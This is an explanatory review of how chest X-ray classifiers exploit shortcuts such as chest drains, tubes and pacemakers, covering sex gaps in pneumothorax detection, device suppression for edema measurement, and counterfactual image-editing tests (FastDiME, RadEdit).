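The pneumothorax part of *Slicing Through Bias* went further than the atelectasis part because drain labels already existed. Olesen and colleagues used the NEATX labels for ChestX-ray14 and the data science students' labels for CheXpert, and kept the labeled images out of training. The classifier gave higher scores to images with drains, for men and women and for patients with and without pneumothorax. Its errors were largest on images that showed only one of the two, either a pneumothorax or a drain. One sentence in the paper describes the slices the other way round, probably by mistake, since the comparisons of scores and errors contradict it.

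The share of patients with a drain also differed between men and women.

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These differences could explain why the gap reversed between the datasets. In ChestX-ray14, more of the men with pneumothorax have a drain, which makes their disease easier for such a classifier to recognize. In CheXpert, more of the men without pneumothorax have one, which gives more of them misleadingly high scores and lowers the AUROC for men.

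A classifier that recognizes only drains illustrates how large the effect could be. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2, where *p* is the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain and *q* is the share of other patients with one. With the CheXpert figures, this gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, a gap of 4 points. In ChestX-ray14, the gap would be about 3 points in favor of men if drains were equally common in men and women without pneumothorax, but nobody had labeled drains in those patients.

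The drain rates are uncertain because both sets of labels leave out images the annotators could not settle. Olesen and colleagues also point out that the drain rate among pneumothorax patients in ChestX-ray14 differs between sets of labels, at 80% in the test images for the NIH audit but below 50% in their own.

To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared the AUROC for men and women in CheXpert on two test sets. In the first, drains occurred as they did in the labeled images, and the gap between the sexes was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). In the second, drains were equally common in men and women, and the gap was no longer significant (*p* > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

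This is better evidence than the lead counts because the team changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it. If drains cause the gap, reducing the classifier's dependence on them could help both men and women. Developers often try to equalize performance between groups directly instead, which can make the classifier worse for the group it served better.

### Why the gap may not have disappeared

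A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. A high value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a sizeable one. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence that an effect exists but never that it is absent.

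Suppose the gap is 4 points before balancing, with a standard error of 1 point, and 2 points afterwards, with a standard error of 1.5. The first result has a *p*-value below 0.001 and the second about 0.18, the same pattern that Olesen and colleagues reported. But half of the gap remains, and the 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from about −1 to 5 points, which includes both zero and the original 4. The 2-point reduction could also be due to chance, since its standard error is 1.8.

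Halsey recommends equivalence tests for this situation. The researcher decides in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, perhaps 1 point, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Reporting the change in the gap with a confidence interval would also help.

Another weakness of the significance test in *Slicing Through Bias* is that it apparently compared AUROCs from ten training runs, with drain labels from the same 972 CheXpert images each time. The *p*-values would then reflect how much the results vary when the network is retrained, but largely miss how much they might vary with different patients. The team also ran the test only on CheXpert, although Weng and colleagues had found the large gaps on ChestX-ray14.

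An earlier result suggests that drains are not the only cause of the difference in AUROC between men and women. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues built all-drain and no-drain test sets, in which drains were equally common in men and women with the same diagnosis, but AUROC was still generally higher for women. They did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

More recent studies have found little difference in AUROC between men and women. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference for pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, and their classifier's AUROC was also only slightly higher with drains than without. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* covered 13 findings and resampled patients instead of training runs. None of its models had a significant sex difference in AUROC in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or ChestX-ray14.

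Those results do not rule out an effect of drains either. In the 2026 study's averages across hospitals, the sex gap for a typical model had to be about 3.5 points to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests. Given the drain rates in CheXpert, a classifier that detected only drains would show a gap of only about 4 points, and one that relied on them partly would probably show less.

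The same study did find significant sex differences in the false positive rate at the shared threshold, in 93 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 of 117 in CheXpert. It recommends examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. If drains are the cause, separate thresholds for men and women would be a poor remedy. A higher threshold for men would reduce false positives among those with drains, but the classifier would also miss more men with an untreated pneumothorax.

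## Pulmonary edema in intensive care, where most patients carry devices

Nearly every patient in intensive care has a device, so having one does little to distinguish patients with pulmonary edema from those without it. But devices cover parts of the lung and add bright areas to the image, which makes fluid in the lungs harder to judge.

### How edema looks and why doctors keep checking it

*Deep Learning to Quantify Pulmonary Edema in Chest Radiographs* (Horng, Liao and colleagues, 2020) used three grades of edema, which correspond to rising pressure in the lung's blood vessels.

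| Grade | Main signs on the radiograph | Typical pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular congestion | Wider vessels in the upper lungs, blurred vessels near the center of the chest | 13–18 mm Hg |
| Interstitial edema | Short thin lines at the edge of the lung (Kerley B lines), thickened airway walls | 18–25 mm Hg |
| Alveolar edema | White areas in both lungs, spreading from the center, and pleural effusion | Above 25 mm Hg |

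Alveolar edema is fairly easy to recognize. Huynh (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Radiographic Assessment of Pulmonary Edema from Serum Biomarkers* that the signs of milder edema are near the limit of what a radiograph can resolve. A wire or tube across the lung can easily hide these signs.

Intensive care units often take daily radiographs because fluid in the lungs changes quickly and treatment depends on it. A patient with septic shock, for example, may need extra fluid at first and drugs to remove it later. The heart failure patients in Horng and colleagues' data averaged 14 radiographs each, and 22% of the intervals between images were a day or less.

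Ventilated patients also need images to check their tubes. *Artificial intelligence in the detection of non-biological materials* recommends a new radiograph whenever staff move a device, after bedside procedures, and when a patient suddenly gets worse. An intensive care archive therefore contains long series of images in which the same tube stays in place while edema develops and clears.

### What a device can still reveal

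Suppose 99% of intensive care patients with edema and 98% of those without it have some kind of device. Seeing a device then multiplies the odds of edema by only 1.01, which barely helps a classifier detect it.

The type of device may still be informative. If 85% of patients with edema and 65% of patients without it have an endotracheal tube, the presence of a tube multiplies the odds of edema by 1.3, and its absence multiplies them by 0.43. A classifier trained only on intensive care patients could learn this shortcut, though it is much weaker than the one in the earlier example, where a device multiplied the odds by 9.

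### Removing devices before measuring edema

Li, Girten and colleagues (2026), in *PCXR-Copilot*, tried to deal with the obstruction by erasing devices from radiographs of children in cardiac intensive care at Boston Children's Hospital. They selected 1,000 of 3,122 images for detailed annotation, covering 100 of the 105 children. Six annotators outlined every device, a senior annotator corrected the outlines, and a clinician made a final check. Outlining and correction took about 343 hours.

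Sternal wires appeared in 732 of the 1,000 images, nasogastric tubes in 578, ECG leads in 536, endotracheal tubes in 423 and chest tubes in 354. The median image contained 19 devices or parts of devices. The team chose only images with at least one device, so the dataset has no comparison group without devices.

The system processes each radiograph in four steps.

1. A network outlines the lungs.
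2. Another network marks every pixel that belongs to a device.
3. An inpainting network replaces the marked pixels with a texture that fits the surrounding image. This is the suppression step.
4. The program calculates the average brightness of the lungs, leaving out the ribs. Fluid makes the lungs whiter, so more edema should give a higher value.

The result of the last step is the edema index:

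index = (1/*N*) · Σ *I*(*x*)

Here *I*(*x*) is the brightness of pixel *x*, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the sum covers the *N* pixels in the lungs but outside the ribs. The program also corrects for exposure settings when the image file records them.

Li and colleagues evaluated the outlining steps with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The average score was 92.7% for lungs and 77.8% for devices. When the network also classified devices by type, it scored 68.2% on the types that appeared in at least 30% of the images.

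Dice is a strict measure for thin objects. If a line is four pixels wide, shifting its outline sideways by one pixel lowers the score to 75%. A score of 77.8% therefore does not mean that the network missed a fifth of the devices, though it did miss parts of some thin wires, which remained visible after suppression.

### How much the devices faded

Suppression lowered the average brightness inside the device regions from 151.1 to 132.0 on a scale from 0 to 255. The difference in brightness between the devices and the surrounding tissue fell from 29.3 to 9.6, so about a third of the contrast remained. This difference is more informative than the average brightness because a perfectly erased device should usually blend in.

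These figures show that the devices became fainter, but nobody can check whether the new pixels match the lung behind them, because there is no image of the same child at the same moment without the equipment. The inpainting network also worked on images of 512 × 512 pixels, while the originals were up to about 2,450 pixels wide. The lower resolution matters little for average brightness, but a doctor looking for Kerley B lines would lose detail.

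Devices seem to have had little effect on the index. Removing ribs and devices together lowered it by a median of 0.063, but devices covered only about 2.2% of the lung area in the median image. Even if suppression had turned all of that area from pure white to pure black, the index would have fallen by only 0.022. With the average fade the team measured, it would have fallen by about 0.002. Most of the change therefore probably came from removing the ribs.

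### Whether suppression improves the assessment of edema

The team tested the index in three ways.

| Test | Devices suppressed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a doctor on which of two images of a child shows more edema (66 pairs) | Yes | AUROC 0.806 |
| Correlation between the index and the share of the lung covered by devices | Compared with and without | 0.049 with, 0.126 without |
| Distinguishing alveolar edema from no edema in adults (361 images) | No | AUROC 0.681 |

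For the first test, the team took the first and last radiographs from each child's longest admission, which gave 97 pairs. A pediatric cardiac intensivist, also an author of the paper, judged the pairs without seeing the index. He rated 31 of them as about the same, which the team left out. The index matched his ratings fairly well on the other 66, but he could see the devices. Children probably have fewer tubes at the end of an admission, and this may have influenced his judgment. The team did not report how well the index would have done on these pairs without suppression.

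Only the second test compared the index with and without suppression, and it measured dependence on devices instead of accuracy. The correlation was weak even before suppression. A lower correlation is not necessarily better, because sicker children tend to have both more devices and more edema, so even a perfect measure of edema would correlate with devices.

The third test used the adult MIMIC-CXR archive because it has public severity grades. The team calculated a simpler version of the index that did not suppress devices, exclude ribs or correct for exposure. Average brightness is evidently a crude measure of edema, since the index's AUROC of 0.681 is far below the 0.87 and 0.99 that Horng and colleagues' two trained networks achieved for the same distinction on a small test set from the same archive.

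*PCXR-Copilot* therefore shows that suppression makes devices fainter and slightly weakens their link with the index, but not that it improves the assessment of edema. The team could have tested this directly with what it already had, by scoring the 66 pairs again with the devices left in.

The index also differs from the classifiers in the earlier experiments because it was not trained on edema labels, so it cannot learn that a tube predicts edema. A tube can distort the index only by being bright. A classifier trained on images with devices suppressed might still learn a shortcut if inpainting left recognizable traces, since patients with more devices would have more traces.

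The system does include one trained edema classifier, which produces a heatmap of the lungs alongside the index. The team trained it on 1,000 images from ChestX-ray14, whose edema labels had slight or no agreement with experts in the NEATX comparison. The program crops the heatmap to the lungs, so a doctor could not see whether the classifier was responding to sternal wires or a pacemaker case. Boston Children's Hospital has built the system into the software its clinicians use to view patient data, but nobody has yet tested its effect on care.

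### Evidence from adults

Researchers often suggest that classifiers might infer edema from devices, but there is very little direct evidence of this in adults. None of the edema studies described here reports accuracy separately for intubated and non-intubated patients, or for patients with and without central lines.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test in *CheXbreak*. They tested ten leading classifiers from the CheXpert competition on 700 studies that radiologists had labeled by hand, and checked whether other findings in an image predicted a classifier's mistakes. Support devices significantly predicted mistakes about effusion in four classifiers, cardiomegaly in three and consolidation (a dense whitening of the lung) in two, but they did not significantly predict mistakes about edema in any of the ten.

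Chen and colleagues' result is weak evidence against a device shortcut for edema, because they counted missed disease and false alarms together. Suppose that among patients with edema, a classifier misses the disease in 20 of 100 without devices and 10 of 100 with them. Among patients without edema, it raises false alarms in 10 of 100 without devices and 20 of 100 with them. It makes 30 mistakes per 200 patients whether or not they have devices, so the presence of a device would not predict mistakes, even though the classifier reports edema more often when a device is present.

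In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Establish Chest X-Ray Image Recognition Model*, Liu, Chiu and colleagues (2022) separated images by whether they showed tubes, wires or other equipment. They trained networks to tell edema from pneumonia in patients aged 65 and over at a hospital in Taiwan. A network trained only on images with equipment had an accuracy of 73.4%, and one trained only on images without it had 74.1%. If the team tested each network on held-out images of the same type as its training images, the equipment did not make the two diseases much harder to tell apart. This comparison would not show whether a classifier gives every patient with a device a higher edema score.

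The team concluded that equipment interferes with learning, mainly because another network, trained on a mixture of images, reached 79.1% accuracy. But that network's data also included 800 radiographs of patients without lung disease, which were easy to classify and would have raised its accuracy even if equipment had no effect.

Liu and colleagues also tried cropping the equipment out of the images. They report that the share of edema cases the network recognized fell from 79.2% to 56.4%, while the share of pneumonia cases it recognized rose from 78.3% to 90.5%. The network may have lost a useful device clue, but a simpler explanation is that the cropped dataset had 1,100 pneumonia images and only 670 edema images, which biases a network toward pneumonia in ambiguous cases. Cropping also removed or distorted parts of the chest.

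Studies limited to intensive care give indirect evidence that a classifier can recognize edema without relying on whether a patient has a device. *A deep learning model enables accurate prediction and quantification of pulmonary edema* (Schulz, Rasch and colleagues, 2023) used 471 radiographs from 431 patients whose lung water had been measured with a dedicated catheter. Because every patient had the catheter, the network could not use its presence to identify those with more fluid. It still separated high from low lung water with an AUROC of 0.98 on 97 test images. However, it could have used other devices as cues, and the result comes from a single hospital.

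The measured labels are another advantage, because a radiologist who sees a ventilator tube may be more likely to report edema. Schulz and colleagues note that agreement between radiograph readings and measured lung water ranged from good to poor in earlier studies. One study they cite found no correlation in critically ill children, which is a reason to be cautious about checking the index in *PCXR-Copilot* against a doctor's reading.

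Sjoding, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning to detect acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest radiographs*, studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung edema that heart failure does not cause. Their network detected it with an AUROC of 0.92 in patients who were all on a ventilator or high-flow oxygen. They compared its performance by age, sex, race and body mass index, but not between patients with and without an endotracheal tube.

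Huynh tested how much networks depend on the lungs by training them to predict a blood marker of heart failure from radiographs, then blurring the lungs in the test images. The AUROC fell by less than 0.02 for networks that used images of 256 × 256 pixels or smaller, and by 0.13 for one that used 1,024 × 1,024. The low-resolution networks were evidently not using fine detail in the lungs. They may have used the size of the heart, the general whiteness of the lungs, which remains after blurring, or devices such as pacemakers, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

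The largest recent dataset, described in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026), could support a better test. It contains 215,381 radiographs of 47,724 intensive care patients in Germany. Radiologists graded congestion in every image using a standard form, whereas ordinary reports may leave out findings that are routine in intensive care. In *VisualCheXbert*, for instance, reports that mentioned atelectasis were less likely to belong to images with a device, probably because radiologists often don't comment on atelectasis in intensive care patients.

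Truhn and colleagues' baseline network had an AUROC of 0.80 for congestion, its lowest for any of the eight findings they assessed. The dataset has no device labels, so they could not report results by device. An endotracheal tube detector could add the missing labels.

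## Removing a pacemaker from the image to test a classifier

Many of the experiments so far compared patients with and without a device, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing each patient's radiograph with a copy in which only the device has changed. They call their editing method FastDiME. The team is at the Technical University of Denmark and includes several of the researchers who studied the gap between men and women.

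### Why a gap between groups is not proof

Weng and colleagues argue that a difference in performance between images with and without a device can suggest a shortcut but cannot confirm one. A short calculation shows why. Let *f*(*s*, *r*) be the score a classifier gives an image, where *s* is 1 if the image shows a device and 0 if it does not, and *r* stands for everything else in the image. Among diseased patients, the difference in average score between those with a device and those without is the sum of two parts:

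- the average of *f*(1, *r*) − *f*(0, *r*) over the patients with a device, which is the effect of the device itself
- the average of *f*(0, *r*) over the patients with a device, minus its average over the patients without one, which is the effect of everything else that differs between the groups

Suppose a classifier's average score is 0.80 for patients with a pacemaker and 0.55 for those without. If erasing the pacemakers from the images lowers the first average to 0.70, the device accounts for 0.10 of the gap. The other 0.15 comes from differences between the patients, such as larger hearts in those with pacemakers. Comparing the two groups' original images gives only the total gap of 0.25. The edited images are meant to substitute for images of the first group without their pacemakers, which nobody has.

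One study the team had in mind was the CheXpert drain experiment, which showed an 8-point gap in AUROC. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had themselves planned to add and remove shortcuts to measure the problem more systematically.

Editing the image also has two practical advantages. It produces a number for each image, whereas someone has to inspect and interpret a heatmap. It requires no diagnosis because it compares two versions of the same image. A hospital could therefore run the test on new radiographs that nobody has labeled for disease.

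### How FastDiME edits a radiograph

To remove a pacemaker, FastDiME uses a diffusion model, as DeCoDEx does, but guides the edit with a device classifier instead of a disease classifier.

1. **Add noise to the original image.** The noisy image at step *t* is

   x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that decreases as *t* increases, so later steps contain more noise. For radiographs, the team started the edit at step 160 of 400, where the image is noisy but the noise has not yet erased it.

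2. **Estimate the clean image.** The diffusion model predicts the noise, written ε̄. Solving the first equation for the image gives

   x̄_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̄) / √ᾱ_t

3. **Work out which way to change it.** The program calculates

   g = λ_c · ∇L_c + λ_1 · ∇L_1

The loss L_c is high when the device classifier still detects a pacemaker in x̄_t, and the loss L_1 is high when x̄_t differs from the original. ∇ is the change in pixels that raises a loss fastest, and λ_c and λ_1 are the weights of the two terms.

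4. **Remove a little noise.** The program draws the next image, x_{t−1}, at random from a normal distribution with mean μ(x_t) − Σ(x_t) · g and variance Σ(x_t). The diffusion model supplies μ and Σ. Subtracting g moves the image toward one without a pacemaker.

5. **Restore everything outside the mask.** The program replaces x_t with

   M_t · x_t + (1 − M_t) · x_t^orig

M_t is 1 for pixels that the edit may change and 0 elsewhere, and x_t^orig is the original image with the noise level for step *t*. The same formula restores the clean estimate, using the original image without noise.

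The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left. To add a pacemaker, it uses the same procedure with the opposite target.

The second step makes FastDiME faster than an older method, DiME, which also needs a clean image at every step but gets it by running all the remaining denoising steps. FastDiME makes a single estimate instead. In the speed test, on photographs of faces, the edit started 60 steps from the end, so DiME needed 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 extra denoising steps. Editing 1,000 photographs took about 12 hours with DiME, 36 minutes with FastDiME without the mask, and 46 minutes with it. The reported speedup of up to 20 times therefore applies to the version without the mask, while the full method is about 16 times faster than DiME.

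The estimate is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. It is blurred at first, but it gives a steadier direction than DiME's images, each of which is a random draw.

The program creates the mask automatically. It compares the estimate with the original, marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, and expands each marked pixel into a 21 × 21 pixel square in the 224 × 224 image. It does so only in the second half of the process, because the early estimates are too blurred.

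### The test on classifiers with a planted shortcut

Weng and colleagues trained classifiers whose dependence on a device they could control, to test whether edited images reveal a shortcut. In their three training sets, 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images showed the device. The device and the disease were unrelated in the 50% set. The paper does not give the shares for healthy images, but they were presumably the reverse (0%, 25% and 50%).

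The team did this for cardiomegaly and pacemakers in CheXpert, using 1,395 training images, and for pneumothorax and chest drains in ChestX-ray14, using 2,771. The classifiers were separate from the network that guided the edits.

The team labeled the pacemakers by hand with LabelMe, a program for outlining objects in images, and published the annotations. The drain labels are less certain, because all those for patients without pneumothorax came from a detector trained only on images labeled with pneumothorax. The training images came from NEATX. The team applied the detector to the remaining images and kept those with a predicted drain probability above 0.8 or below 0.01.

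Each classifier then scored three test sets. The first had the same association between device and disease as its training set. The second was balanced, with equal numbers in the four groups (388 images for pacemakers and 1,728 for drains). The third was the balanced set after FastDiME had removed the device from every image that had one and added one to every image that did not. The last three columns of the table compare the scores for the second and third sets.

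| Device | Diseased training images with device | AUROC, same association | AUROC, balanced | Average change after removal | Average change after addition | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
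| Drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| Drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |

The two AUROC columns confirm that the team succeeded in planting a shortcut. When every cardiomegaly patient in training had a pacemaker, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.58 once pacemakers and cardiomegaly were unrelated. AUROC did not drop in the comparable Michigan experiment, perhaps partly because pacemakers were much rarer among its patients.

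Editing the images revealed the same dependence on pacemakers without using the diagnoses. Erasing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of cardiomegaly by an average of 0.40 in the classifier with the strongest shortcut, by 0.14 in the one with a weaker shortcut, and not at all in the one trained on balanced data.

The last column, which gives the average size of the change, is harder to interpret. Pacemakers did not help predict the label in the balanced training data, yet removing them still changed that classifier's score by 0.12 on average. The increases and decreases cancelled out, so they probably came from accidental changes to the image. The average size was only slightly larger for the 75% set, at 0.15, although removal had a clear effect there. The signed average is therefore the better measure of a shortcut, because the average size overstates how much a classifier relies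 on pacemakers if it is sensitive to small alterations.

### Whether only the device changed

The test works only if the edit removes the pacemaker without changing anything else that affects the classifier's score. If FastDiME also made the heart smaller when it erased a pacemaker, the cardiomegaly score would fall even in a classifier that ignored pacemakers. Kumar and colleagues saw the reverse when their editing method removed an enlarged heart and erased the pacemaker with it.

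Other radiograph editors have also made unintended changes. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows an example in which three existing methods changed a patient's apparent race while adding edema, and a fourth changed the apparent age. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) measured unintended shifts in race and sex when a standard method edited a finding in MIMIC-CXR images.

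As precautions, Weng and colleagues used the mask and trained the device classifier only on diseased patients. If all the patients have cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart no longer distinguishes those with pacemakers from those without, so the classifier is less likely to push the edit toward a smaller heart. The second precaution is incomplete because patients with pacemakers may have larger hearts even within that group.

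Results from the classifiers trained on balanced data also suggest that removing the pacemaker did not alter the signs of disease. These classifiers had to rely on those signs because devices did not predict the diagnosis in their training data. If removal had shrunk the heart, their cardiomegaly scores should have fallen, but the average changed by only 0.01. If the edits had blurred the signs of disease, their AUROC should have dropped, but it went from 0.73 to 0.74 for cardiomegaly and from 0.71 to 0.70 for pneumothorax. However, these classifiers were mediocre and could have missed subtle changes.

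This check cannot rule out that the edit also changed other features that accompany a pacemaker. Patients with pacemakers may also be older, or have sternal wires or ECG leads. When every diseased training image has a pacemaker, all of these features predict the disease, and the classifier can learn any of them. If the edit faded a sternal wire, that classifier's score could fall while the balanced classifier's score stayed the same. The wire would then account for part of the measured effect.

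The mask limits such changes but does not prevent them all. On 202 CheXpert images with pacemakers, it reduced the average pixel difference between the original and edited images from 0.108 to 0.090. Widening the marked spots to 11 pixels instead of the standard 21 reduced the difference further, to 0.070, and the edits affected the device classifier almost as much. Much of the change made at the standard setting was therefore unnecessary for removing the pacemaker.

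Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) present *MedDiME*, a successor to FastDiME from the same university. They criticize FastDiME's mask for relying on pixel differences, which may not coincide with the device. Their mask selects the locations where a change would most affect the device classifier. For CheXpert, it selects 30% of the locations at each step and then widens the selection, so it still covers far more than a pacemaker. They use larger images (512 × 512 pixels) but compare only the quality of the edits and do not test a disease classifier.

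### Traces and failed edits

An edit might also leave a smudge or an unnatural texture that the classifier might respond to. If the classifier were responding to such flaws in general, its score should shift in the same direction whether the program added or removed a device. With the strongest pacemaker shortcut, the score fell by 0.40 after removal and rose by 0.26 after addition, as it would if the classifier were responding to the device itself.

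As a more direct control in their test of beam direction, Xing and colleagues also rescored each original image after flipping it, shifting it slightly or altering its colors. As the shortcut grew stronger, the share of answers that changed stayed flat for these controls but not for the edited images. The nearest equivalent for pacemakers would be to redraw a patch of the same size on the side of the chest without the device, but Weng and colleagues did not report doing this.

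Failed edits, by contrast, hide a shortcut. The team measured success by how much an edit changed the device classifier's probability. The average change was 0.76 for images with pacemakers but 0.22 for images with drains. With that average, at most 28% of the drain images could have changed by 0.8 or more, so few can have gone from clearly showing a drain to clearly showing none.

This probably explains the unexpected result for drains in the table, where removal lowered the pneumothorax score by only 0.04 even though the classifier had learned a strong shortcut. Some images may also have been wrongly labelled as containing a drain, in which case there was nothing to remove. The scores may also have been close to 1 already, where even a tenfold fall in the odds of disease only lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.990. Reporting the change in odds would have avoided this last problem.

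Adding a pacemaker has a weaker effect than removing one. With the 75% training set, removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.14, but adding one raised it by only 0.03, about the same as in the balanced classifier. Zeng and colleagues consider pacemakers too intricate for current diffusion models to draw realistically, and tested only removal. Weng's team also assessed edit quality only on images that already had a device, although its shortcut test included both adding and removing.

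*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) sets out requirements that could make such checks more systematic. Effectiveness requires that an edit meant to remove the device does remove it. Composition requires that asking for a pacemaker in an image that already has one changes nothing. Reversibility requires that removing the pacemaker and then restoring it brings back the original image. FastDiME's evaluation tests only effectiveness, and it uses the same classifier that guided the edits, so an edit could pass and still leave part of a lead in place.

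An independent classifier would provide a better check, though not a perfect one. Xing and colleagues found that an effusion classifier gave the original answer for only 77% of images after their editor had changed the device, but the figures were similar after edits to the patient's sex (79%) and age (76%). Much of the disagreement probably comes from the effusion classifier's own errors rather than from damage done by the device edit. In another of their tests, the apparent success rate for editing effusions ranged from 32% to 47% on identical images, depending on which of six classifiers was used.

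A radiologist who did not know which images were edited could settle some of these questions by checking whether the pacemaker and its leads were gone and whether the heart looked the same size. FastDiME's paper shows example images but reports no review by radiologists. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes another radiograph editor, lists a lack of expert review among the weaknesses of existing tools.

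### From planted shortcuts to ordinary classifiers

The experiment shows that FastDiME can detect a pacemaker shortcut when there is one. Weng and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on their selected sets, so they did not measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on pacemakers.

The 100% set is the least realistic of the three, because no hospital archive has a perfect association between pacemakers and disease. In this set, every diseased patient has a pacemaker and no healthy patient does, so the network can solve the training task by recognizing the pacemaker and gains nothing by also learning what an enlarged heart looks like.

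The 75% set still differs from an archive in how common the device is. If 25% of its healthy images have a pacemaker, seeing one multiplies the odds of cardiomegaly by 3. In an archive where 20% of patients have cardiomegaly, and pacemakers appear in 8% of those patients and 2% of the rest, seeing one would multiply the odds by 4, making it stronger evidence. But only about 3% of the archive's images would show a pacemaker, compared with half of the images in the experiment. Learning to recognize pacemakers would therefore lower the average training penalty much less, and the network might learn to do so late or not at all.

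The training sets were also small. Trained on about 1,400 images, the balanced classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.73 for cardiomegaly. A classifier that is poor at detecting cardiomegaly from the heart itself can improve its predictions more by using a pacemaker as a cue than one trained on 200,000 images can.

Testing an ordinary classifier this way would not require skewed training. An evaluator could take a classifier trained on all of CheXpert, erase the pacemakers from the same 202 test images that Weng and colleagues edited, and measure the average change in the cardiomegaly score. If individual scores fluctuated about as much as in the balanced classifier, the standard error would be roughly 0.01, so chance would rarely produce an average drop of 0.03. The edits could still cause a drop that small by changing the heart slightly but consistently, so the evaluator would also need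 the control edits and the radiologist's review.

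## Tests that erase the disease and leave the device

Erasing a pacemaker from an image shows how much a classifier's score depends on it. The opposite test erases the disease, leaves the device in place and checks whether the classifier still reports disease. The edited images show a device without the disease, a combination that real test sets often lack. In CANDID-PTX, a public dataset with outlines of pneumothoraces and chest drains, only about 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. One test set of 1,865 images had 16 such images, so a classifier that got all 16 wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

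### Why a text prompt also removes the drain

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) created more of these images with a diffusion model that follows text prompts. They trained it on 487,680 radiographs from three public archives, each paired with the summary of its report or a list of its findings.

The simplest way to erase a pneumothorax is to prompt the model for a normal image. The team used "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common phrase in reports on normal chests. This prompt-only method, called LANCE, removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. Drains and pneumothoraces occur together in the training images, so the model had learned to associate them, as PRISM had associated pacemakers with enlarged hearts.

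An image edited this way cannot test whether a classifier relies on the drain, because the drain is gone too, and a classifier that recognizes only drains would correctly report no pneumothorax. In another example, the prompt "No pneumothorax" left most of the drain but turned the pneumothorax into something like a wire and altered the heart, abdomen and arms.

An alternative called DiffEdit changes only a region that it selects by comparing the old and new prompts. Its regions overlapped poorly with human outlines of the pneumothorax (a Dice score of 18.4%) and often included the drain. The edit can also leave a visible border because everything outside the region stays unchanged.

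### One mask to edit and one to keep

RadEdit uses two masks drawn from human outlines. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. The program adds noise to the original image, records the noisy version at every step, and then removes the noise as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_p) and once without it (ε_0).
2. Inside the edit mask, the program uses ε_0 + *w* · (ε_p − ε_0), with *w* = 15. This pushes the image much further toward the prompt than ε_p alone would. Outside the mask it uses ε_0.
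3. The program removes a little noise.
4. Inside the keep mask, it restores the recorded version of the original.

The prompt therefore directly changes only the pneumothorax. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible border. Where the masks overlap, the keep mask overrides the other because the program applies it last.

This rule leaves a strip of the original image around the tube, and the strip may contain some of the pneumothorax because a drain often runs through the air it is meant to remove. The strip can be wider than the tube, since the team widened the outlines and the program works on a compressed image in which each cell represents 8 × 8 pixels. In the 2024 conference version, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and their co-authors acknowledge that overlapping structures can make an edit fail.

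### Removing the pneumothorax from 628 images

The team filtered the edits with BioViL-T, a model trained on radiographs and reports that converts images and text into lists of numbers. The filter measures whether the image changed in the same direction as its description:

score = (Δ*I* · Δ*T*) / (‖Δ*I*‖ ‖Δ*T*‖)

Here Δ*I* is the change in the image's numbers, and Δ*T* is the change from "Pneumothorax" to "No acute cardiopulmonary process". A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team discarded edits that scored below 0.2, which left 628 images (629 in the table of results). They warn that BioViL-T may be biased. If it associates drains with the word "pneumothorax", for instance, the filter could reject good edits because the drain is still there.

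The team then tested two classifiers, training each five times. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Classifier | Trained on | Task | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CANDID-PTX | Detect pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| EfficientNet U-Net | SIIM-ACR, another public dataset | Detect and outline pneumothorax | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show a pneumothorax, so the 82% that the first classifier labeled positive and the 18% that the second did were false positives.

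The fall from 93.3% to 17.9% does not measure the size of the shortcut, because the real test set contains mostly other kinds of patients. The classifier's answers on the same images before editing would be a better baseline, but the paper does not report them. If the classifier had detected 95% of these pneumothoraces, erasing them would have changed its answer for only about 13% of the images.

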